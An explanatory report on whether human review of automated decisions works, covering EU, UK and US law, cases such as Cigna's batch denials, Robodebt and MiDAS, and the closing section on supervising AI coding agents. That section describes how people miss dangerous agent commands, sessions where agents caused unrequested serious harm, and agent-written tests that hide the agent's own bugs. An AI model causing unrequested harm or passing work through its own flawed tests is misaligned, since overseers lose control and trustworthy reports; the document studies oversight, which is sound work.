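In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new version would list the conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The proposal would also make it easier for a company to justify automating a decision as necessary for a contract. At present, the company's case is weaker if a person could have made the decision just as effectively. Under the proposal, showing that a person could have made the decision would no longer be enough to prove that automation was unnecessary.

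The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has been more cautious. Its April 2026 note on a compromise text, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, kept the prohibition but accepted the change on contracts. The governments agreed on a negotiating position in October, but White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

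Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the Commission's proposal to the Uber cases. Under the proposal, Uber could have argued that it needed automated fraud detection for its contracts with drivers, even though people could have done the job. The drivers might also have struggled to get their evidence, because the proposal could let a company refuse a data request made for a purpose other than data protection, such as an employment dispute. The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would require the company to show that the person had an abusive intention.

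The institute has an interest in protecting workers, but its point about evidence is sound. If only the employer knows how a review works, nobody else can easily show that it is nominal.

### The United Kingdom's replacement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22. An organisation may now automate significant decisions about people if it tells each person about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain where the organisation uses specially protected data, such as health records.

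Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. When judging this, an organisation must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about someone. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, gives a fuller test in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the old Article 22. Reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The new articles changed when an organisation may do without a reviewer, but the test is still a sensible description of what a reviewer has to do.

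### The duty to inquire

English public law offers another way to challenge a careless approval, whether or not software made the decision alone. In 1976, a newly elected council in Tameside dropped its predecessor's plan to end selection by ability in its schools. The education secretary ordered the council to carry out the plan, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that he had no proper basis for the order. Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information he needs to answer it.

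Suppose a housing officer stops a tenant's rent support because software has flagged him as absent. She has checked whether the software flagged him, but the legal question is whether he still qualifies. If she knows the software ignores his reasons for being away, reasonable steps would surely include asking him for them. On this argument, the housing office can't defend the decision just by pointing to her approval, because the duty concerns what she found out before she approved it.

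A 2020 ruling on facial recognition gives the argument some support. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. Officers checked each match before acting on it, but the court did not accept those checks as a substitute for investigating the software. However, the ruling rested on a duty in equality law, not on *Tameside*.

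The *Tameside* duty binds only public bodies, so it would not help the woman at the bank. Judges also largely let officials decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable official would have been satisfied with so little. A welfare office with thousands of claims could argue that it was reasonable to rely on a well-tested system. Its case would be much weaker if it had never tested the system, or if the claimant had told the office something important that the system left out.

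### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit and welfare. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their results, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

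The example of the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not achieve much. The Act sets a stricter rule for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, requiring two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Having a person make the final decision doesn't by itself exempt a company from Article 14. The Act does exempt some systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that do only preparatory work, as long as they don't profile people. Developers may therefore be tempted to understate how much a system's advice influences decisions.

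Article 14 was due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and EU governments provisionally agreed to move the date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### American rules on insurance and human involvement

Some US rules specify who must make a decision. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Insurers may use AI in the process, but the AI may not deny care by itself.

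Arizona followed in July 2026 with a law that requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, also require a suitable health professional to review a denial made on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

These rules amount to selective review because insurers can approve care automatically, and a clinician sees only the proposed denials. She can help patients whose care would otherwise be wrongly denied. The only errors she can add are needless approvals, which cost the insurer money but rarely harm a patient as much as missing necessary treatment. Time is again the weak point. A law can require a clinician to make the decision, but it can't ensure that she opens the file, and journalists have reported that insurers' doctors signed denials in batches.

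California's privacy regulator has written one of the clearest definitions of human involvement. A person must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Rijo reports that the state approved the rules in September 2025 and that the duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027. Businesses that use technology to decide on matters such as loans, housing and jobs without such a person will have to notify people, explain the process on request, and usually let them opt out or appeal to a human.

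An earlier draft would have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A bank whose underwriter meets the definition therefore avoids these duties, no matter how much the software influences her decisions.

### What the rules assume about reviewers

The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper warns against several assumptions that employers and lawmakers make about reviewers, including that a decision can't be automated if a person supervises it. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

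Frequent agreement doesn't prove that the officers had stopped thinking, but the paper's remedy doesn't require proof. The paper proposes that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is making the decisions and design its oversight accordingly.

The paper also questions whether people near a system have the power to change its results. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

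The paper treats oversight as meaningful only if it improves decisions. This is a much higher standard than the legal tests, and the paper does not present it as an interpretation of the law. To enforce it, a regulator would need error figures that few organisations collect and that the legal tests don't require.

### Why companies add a thin human step

Article 22 gives a company a reason to employ a reviewer who does very little, a loophole that Green objected to. A bank that automates a refusal needs one of the three legal grounds for doing so, and it usually has to let the applicant contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. It can avoid these requirements, though not the rest of the GDPR, by adding a reviewer whose involvement passes as meaningful.

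Suppose a bank handles 100,000 applications a year. Reviewing each one for 10 seconds would take an employee about 280 hours, or a couple of months' work. Reviewing each one for 10 minutes would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for roughly ten people. If nobody investigates, the bank gets the same legal benefit either way.

The applicant may then be worse off than if the bank had openly automated her refusal. She could have asked for a person to review an automated refusal, but with a nominal reviewer in place, the bank can reply that a person has already reviewed hers.

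Investigations reduce this incentive, particularly if the company has to prove that its reviewers did their job. But they depend on someone complaining and on a regulator having time to pursue the complaint. PPC Land reports a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five people did not know they had a right to human intervention. It also cites European figures showing that the Dutch regulator imposed fines in only 0.03 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023.

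Lawmakers could instead give people the same rights no matter how the organisation made its decision. A bank would gain little from a nominal reviewer if every refused applicant could get an explanation and a fresh look at her case. This would cost more, because many more people could ask for a review, and the second reviewer would need enough time and authority to do better than the first.

The UK has weakened the incentive in another way, by making most automated decisions lawful. A British bank now needs a nominal reviewer less to stay within the law, but it can still use one to avoid the safeguards, which apply only when there is no meaningful human involvement. It also has less reason to pay for a thorough reviewer, since it may now automate the decision and deal with complaints as they arise.

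## Investigations of failed or missing human review

To find out whether a review is nominal, someone has to establish what the reviewers did with each case. Journalists, courts and public inquiries have done this for a few systems, and their reports show step by step how a review failed. They can't show how often reviews fail, because a review that works leaves little record. People rarely sue over a correct refusal or open an inquiry into an official who quietly fixed a mistake.

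### Cigna's batch denials

In 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was short of vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A doctor employed by Cigna to review claims had signed the denial letter. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found from internal records that the same doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

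Cigna kept a list, known as PXDX, of the tests and procedures it would pay for with each diagnosis. Software compared claims with the list and flagged mismatches. Where the law requires a doctor to review medical denials, regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors instead signed the denials in batches without opening a file, and one former employee said a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

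Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken 50,000 hours, the full-time work of about 145 doctors over the same two months.

An ordinary denial required review by a nurse and a doctor, which could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so Cigna had often paid for them. Signing denials in batches made it cheap to refuse these claims. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, its staff estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases each had cleared.

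Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It also said that nobody goes without care because the review takes place after treatment. That is true of the test already done, but the patient still gets the bill and may hesitate to have another test.

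Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. A doctor who opens the file adds something only when the list is wrong, as it was for van Terheyden, whose file contained a result showing that he had the deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previous record of a deficiency, although such a record would almost certainly have required a test. An outside doctor reversed the decision seven months after his test. Giving the first reviewer more time might not have been enough, since the second evidently looked at the records and still got it wrong.

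Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023. In their complaint, they called PXDX an "improper scheme" to deny claims automatically (quoted in Crooks and Liars, 2023). One plaintiff's doctor had referred her for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer.

### naviHealth's predictions

Cigna's doctors could in principle have disagreed with the software. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, patients' families say that staff at its subsidiary naviHealth risked losing their jobs if they disagreed with the software used there.

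naviHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. The families' original complaint, from November 2023, alleges that managers told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. If that target applied to each patient, it would have allowed an employee to depart from a 20-day prediction by only about five hours.

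UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that owns naviHealth, called it a guide to the care a patient may need. As Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the spokesperson said coverage decisions follow Medicare criteria and the terms of each plan. Both accounts could be partly right, because a prediction with no official role can still determine the outcome if managers judge staff against it.

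The court has not decided who is right. It has let only the contract claims go ahead, according to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The families argue in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that members paid premiums for a claims review and got nH Predict instead. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents in six of the seven categories the families requested, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents should help show how much freedom the staff had.

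The case was still at an early stage in September 2026. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) is dated 4 September. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 September to provide expert evidence in support of a class action.

### What appeals can't measure

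The 2023 complaint also alleges that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. The families wrongly treat the first figure as the tool's error rate.

Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 claims. At those rates, 200 patients appeal and 180 win. The insurer made at least 180 mistakes, but nobody has rechecked the other 99,800 denials, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

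Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. An appeal may also include a doctor's letter that the first reviewer didn't have, or the insurer may concede because fighting would cost more than the claim. But some of the patients with the best cases may be too ill to appeal. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PXDX denial, and some people may pay a bill for a few hundred dollars even if the denial was wrong.

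Finding the error rate requires rechecking a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. Michigan later went further and rechecked all of its unemployment fraud cases.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's fraud system went further than Cigna, because for many cases they removed the person altogether.

Robodebt searched for people who had been overpaid welfare. Recipients reported their earnings every two weeks, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a person earns A$39,000 in six months of work, then spends six months on benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging gives earnings of A$1,500 for every fortnight of the year, so the software calculates a debt for the months without work.

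According to *Robodebt*, an account by the Australian Greens, a political party, the Robodebt scheme replaced manual audits, and the government expected to recover A$1.7 billion over five years. An official doing a manual audit could have asked an employer for payslips, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with records several years old.

By Christmas 2016, the government was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal. The errors were public knowledge by then. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, but the government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. Until then, the scheme continued even though a tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual appeals, as Community Legal Centres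 Australia recounts in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices later gave evidence to the Royal Commission, a public inquiry.

The Robodebt Royal Commission's 2023 report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, concludes that income averaging, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." He also notes that Robodebt was not technically AI.

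An official who applied the same averaging would have calculated the same wrong debt. A reviewer could have helped only if they had access to fortnightly earnings and permission to drop a debt that those earnings didn't support.

### MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to find and punish benefit fraud, and its staff followed the same rules as the software. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes each step of the process.

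MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, the software spread it evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, sometimes years after the benefits had ended. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post, and MiDAS treated silence as deliberate fraud. It also found fraud if a claimant ticked "I needed the money" as a reason for believing they were entitled to benefits, even if they denied giving false information. The penalty was usually two to four times the overpayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

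Staff could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire, but those who decided cases used the same "logic trees" as the software. In Michelle Davison's case, the agency sent the questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived, and a later letter came back undelivered. She then called and gave the address of a homeless shelter. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and two weeks later it found her guilty of fraud. A claims examiner swore that he had decided the case himself and that his manager had approved it. Davison won her appeal in 2017.

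After claimants sued, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency rechecked its fraud findings. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for people who had not appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

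The better-known 93 per cent figure comes from an earlier batch of automated cases, in which reviewers overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings (Associated Press, 2017).

The gap between 85 and 44 per cent doesn't measure how much the investigators helped. Reviewers overturned every finding based on a failure to reply, and these were common among the automated cases. The cases that went to investigators may also have been different from the start. The line between automated and investigated cases is uncertain too, because the agency once estimated that only about 15 per cent of its findings were fully automated in the sense the claimants meant.

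The 44 per cent is more informative because it shows how many findings failed despite some human handling. Partway through the review, the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 72 per cent of the reversals in cases with staff involvement came from averaged quarterly wages. The staff had relied on the same bad figure as the software. In another 15 per cent, the agency reached the claimant and got new information, which it might have obtained by calling the first time.

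The agency said that most people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. The reversals still matter a great deal, because the penalty for fraud is up to four times the overpayment.

Michigan also shows that appeal figures can understate how often automated decisions are wrong. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program* cites a state audit in which 64 per cent of appeals against automated findings ended in reversal or dismissal. Reviewers reversed 85 per cent of the automated cases that nobody had appealed. The standards differed, but the people who did not appeal plainly did not have weaker cases.

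A contractor had recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud", so the agency set out to remove that reluctance, which now looks like good judgment. Some staff did object. The court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records that Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, said his advice against the logic trees "went unheeded". Geskey was a defendant, so he had reason to say this. But the agency's director also testified that she switched off automatic findings because staff had warned her that the system found fraud too often. She did so four months after claimants sued.

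According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. They waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### Signed court filings

Many lawyers have signed court filings that cite cases an AI system invented. These lawyers had the authority to change the filings and the training to judge them, and they could have looked up a cited case in minutes.

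In 2023, a judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited fake cases from ChatGPT. By 23 November 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had found 2,334 decisions worldwide involving hallucinated material (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most concern people without lawyers. In early October, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, 361 of them from 2026. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587. Where there was a payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.

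Recent penalties have been tougher. In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years. The court said a "cursory check" of its database could have revealed many of her errors, as So (2026) reports in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*. Some of the cases she cited were real but contradicted her argument, and she would have had to read them to notice the contradiction. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

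Lack of time can still contribute to a failed review. In Delaware, a local lawyer received a brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its false citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found all three lawyers had broken the rules but fined only the other two, $3,000 each.

The number of cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The recent figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He credits the decline mainly to better AI rather than more careful lawyers. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

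Invented citations come to light fairly quickly because opposing lawyers have the means and motive to check them. A New York judge ordered one lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his fake citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The people affected by Cigna's denials had no similar view of the file.

### Stanislav Petrov

In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the air defence forces, had to decide whether to treat the alert as real. He correctly judged that it was false. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered it.

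MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* gives the small number of missiles as one of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alert. A country starting a nuclear war would be expected to launch far more than five. The system detected light, but Petrov also knew something about how such a war would probably begin, so he could check the alert against information the system had not used.

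Another reason for his decision was that he did not want to complete the destruction of the planet, even if the attack was real. That reason would have led him to reject a true alarm too, so his decision is only partly evidence that he could tell a false alarm from a real one. It was still sensible, because acting on a false alarm would have been much worse than dismissing a real one.

The article warns against concluding too much from a single case, since nobody hears about the times a warning system correctly raised no alarm. The same caution applies to the failures.

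### What the failures had in common

These cases can't prove what makes a review fail, because offices that never made the news may have worked in much the same way. But Cigna and the two benefit systems share several features that would let errors get through review anywhere.

Reviewers in these cases did not reliably have independent evidence. Cigna's doctors did not open the file, and Michigan's staff relied on averaged wages. Petrov and the outside doctor who reviewed van Terheyden's test could both compare the result with other evidence. The lawyers could too, and they faced penalties for mistakes, but they didn't look, so access to evidence is not enough unless the reviewer uses it.

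Institutions also benefited when people did not contest a decision. If they did nothing, patients owed the bill and claimants were treated as fraudsters. Uber's suspended drivers were in a similar position. Each unchallenged error saved the institution money, and the people who could have paid for a slower review had counted on those savings.

When someone successfully objected, the correction usually applied only to that person's case. Cigna paid van Terheyden's bill, and Australian tribunals cancelled individual debts, but the rules that had caused the errors stayed in use. Managers could have found the pattern much sooner by rechecking cases at random. If Michigan had investigated 20 of its automated fraud findings in the first month, and they were like those it later reviewed, about 17 would have failed review.

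## Human approval of work done by AI agents

Cigna's doctors and the underwriter each had a single recommendation to judge, but someone supervising an AI agent has to judge work that the agent does itself. If a bank asks a coding agent to fix a fault in its payment software, the agent might read forty files, change six, run the tests, see one fail and change two more files before reporting that it has finished. The engineer in charge can approve each action before the agent takes it, or let the agent finish and then inspect the result.

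An engineer who approves an agent's actions one at a time can't see how each command fits into the fifty that follow. If the engineer reviews only the final result, most of the choices behind it are hidden. The engineer also has more to check, because the agent can produce in minutes what used to take the engineer a day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

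### Approving one command at a time

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A user can also compare a plan with what she wanted, but she may learn very little from a single command.

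To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. An automated check that looks for destructive or irreversible actions blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

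The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so having a person review everything the check let through would have added very little.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

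Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own work. The experiment also doesn't show how often the automated check blocks harmless commands, which is half of what goes into the break-even formula. Such mistakes probably do less harm here than in lending, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task or ask the user.

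Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

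In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The Amazon engineer's criticism

In June 2026, news sites reported that Amazon considered human approval of AI agents a failure. The story comes from an interview that Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, gave to the technology site The Register. *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* (The Next Web) and *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) both credit that interview.

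Brandwine's quoted words are milder than the headlines. He said that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", and that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well but soon do a poor job. He compared them to hospital nurses, who run to every alarm on their first day but respond less and less after weeks of false ones. He gave a talk on this kind of decline in 2017, well before AI agents were common.

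Neither article gives measurements of people approving agents' work. Anthropic's experiment, published in August, supports Brandwine's claim that people get worse over time, but not the claim that they start well. Its testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Hembree also points out that Amazon sells services for running AI agents, and customers can run far more of them if nobody has to approve each step.

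Amazon has meanwhile added human review elsewhere. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company introduced extra reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents linked to AI-assisted software changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer who studies a finished change has a very different job from someone who clicks through hundreds of commands.

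Brandwine would instead hold the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does. Amazon gives each agent its own identity and logs whom the agent was working for. Holding the deployer responsible seems fairer than blaming a tired approver, as long as the deployer can control what the agent is allowed to do. Otherwise the deployer becomes another of Elish's moral crumple zones. Knowing whom to blame doesn't prevent the damage, so Amazon also limits its agents' permissions.

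### How developers oversee agents

People approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

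Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have switched from approving actions to watching for trouble. Some of the increase in interruptions would happen anyway, because a user who reviews each command before it runs can reject a bad one without interrupting. Still, about a third of interruptions corrected the agent or gave it missing technical context, so these users were often contributing something it lacked.

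Anthropic estimated that, on the service other companies use to build on its models, people were involved in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. A complex task gives the agent more chances to go wrong, but approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the task with it, and reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched it work, which doesn't fit well with Anthropic's description of active monitoring, but they also tended to give their agents small tasks that finished quickly.

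Reviewing the finished code was hard because the developers hadn't written it. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent a long time working out how the code worked. An agent asked to fix one thing might also change others, so developers felt they had to read everything again after each correction. If a review takes 20 minutes and the agent needs three attempts, the developer spends an hour reviewing.

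Many developers therefore took shortcuts. They judged the agent's plan instead of its code, skimmed the results, or accepted code because it passed its tests. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought it "looked legit", and released it.

Relying on tests is probably the best of these shortcuts, since a test can provide evidence independent of the agent's account of its work. But tests cover only what somebody thought to check, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on code that passed its tests and still didn't work properly. The risk is greater if the agent also wrote the tests. For example, an agent can wrongly exclude the delivery charge from a refund in the code and make the same mistake in the test, which the code then passes.

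Another developer gave two agents the same task and was more confident when they agreed. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows the limits of this idea with eight versions of a system that used GPT-4o to sort questions to the British prime minister by topic. Even when all eight versions chose the same topic, human coders had chosen a different one about a fifth of the time. Two agents built on different models may share fewer faults, but their agreement is still weaker evidence than a check against the facts.

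### Counting the time spent checking

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) asks what it means for AI to save time. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

In Lijo's example, two analysts each need a one-page brief with figures from three companies' accounts, which would take 90 minutes by hand. Both get a draft from an AI. One checks it against the accounts, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other only reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. The second analyst would look more productive if only time were measured, but that brief still contains two wrong figures that somebody will have to deal with.

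Lijo proposes measuring the average time saved and the increase in the share of finished work that still contains an error. Dividing the minutes saved by that increase gives the break-even defect cost. If an error takes longer than this to fix, the faster method loses more time than it saves.

The table adds invented error rates to Lijo's times and assumes that each error in a finished brief costs five hours.

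| Method | Working time | Briefs with an error | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 90 minutes | 2% | 96 minutes |
| AI draft, checked carefully | 34 minutes | 2% | 40 minutes |
| AI draft, skimmed | 6 minutes | 20% | 66 minutes |

Compared with working by hand, skimming saves 84 minutes per brief but adds 18 errors per 100 briefs, so it breaks even at nearly eight hours lost per added error (84 ÷ 0.18 minutes). Compared with careful checking, it saves only 28 minutes per brief and adds the same number of errors, so the break-even point falls to about two and a half hours. If an error's effect lies between those two figures, an employer who compared skimming only with working by hand would choose it and miss the better option, careful checking.

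Lijo applies the measure to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants given GPT-4 and some advice on using it took 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60 per cent of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5 per cent of those working without it. Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to fix, and it is hard to imagine fixing a client's business decision that quickly.

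Checking can also use up most of the time saved. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39 per cent of the time. If an expert reviewed every draft and redid the other 61 per cent from scratch, the average would be about 360 minutes, a saving of 11 per cent. Experts should have to redo fewer drafts from models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025. But even a perfect model could make this process at most 3.7 times faster, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on the review.

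There is less data on code review. The research group METR timed 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks and found that AI tools from early 2025 made them about 19 per cent slower. After another programmer had reviewed their code, they spent an average of 14.9 minutes on fixes when they could use AI and 9.7 when they couldn't, a difference that may be due to chance. A follow-up in late 2025 suggested that AI was by then saving time for developers from the first study, but only nine of them took part.

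### How long to keep checking

Lijo also works out how long a reviewer should check a draft. Suppose an error wastes 600 minutes if it gets out but only 10 if the reviewer finds it, so finding it saves 590. If a draft contains an error, the reviewer takes 5 minutes on average to find it. Another minute of checking saves about 118 minutes (590 ÷ 5) multiplied by the chance that the draft still has an undiscovered error. The reviewer should stop when that chance falls to 1 in 118, or about 0.85 per cent, because another minute of checking would then save only about a minute.

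This stopping point does not depend on how good the AI is. She should check each draft for about 12 minutes if 10 per cent of drafts contain an error, and for less than a minute if 1 per cent do. Either way, 0.85 per cent of the finished briefs contain an error. A better AI saves her time but does not make the finished work more accurate until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85 per cent, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

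This assumes she knows the AI's error rate. If she believes it is 1 per cent when it is really 10, she will check for less than a minute and let errors through in about 8.5 per cent of briefs. To be 95 per cent sure that the rate was low enough to stop checking, she would first have to check 352 drafts in a row carefully and find no errors.

Lijo tested the effect of false confidence on an AI reviewer, so the results can't show how people would behave. When the reviewer was told that 3 per cent of drafts contained an error, rather than the true 30 per cent, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs. A wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer was given the true rate. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the wrong figures got through because it hadn't looked up those lines.

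### What people still contribute

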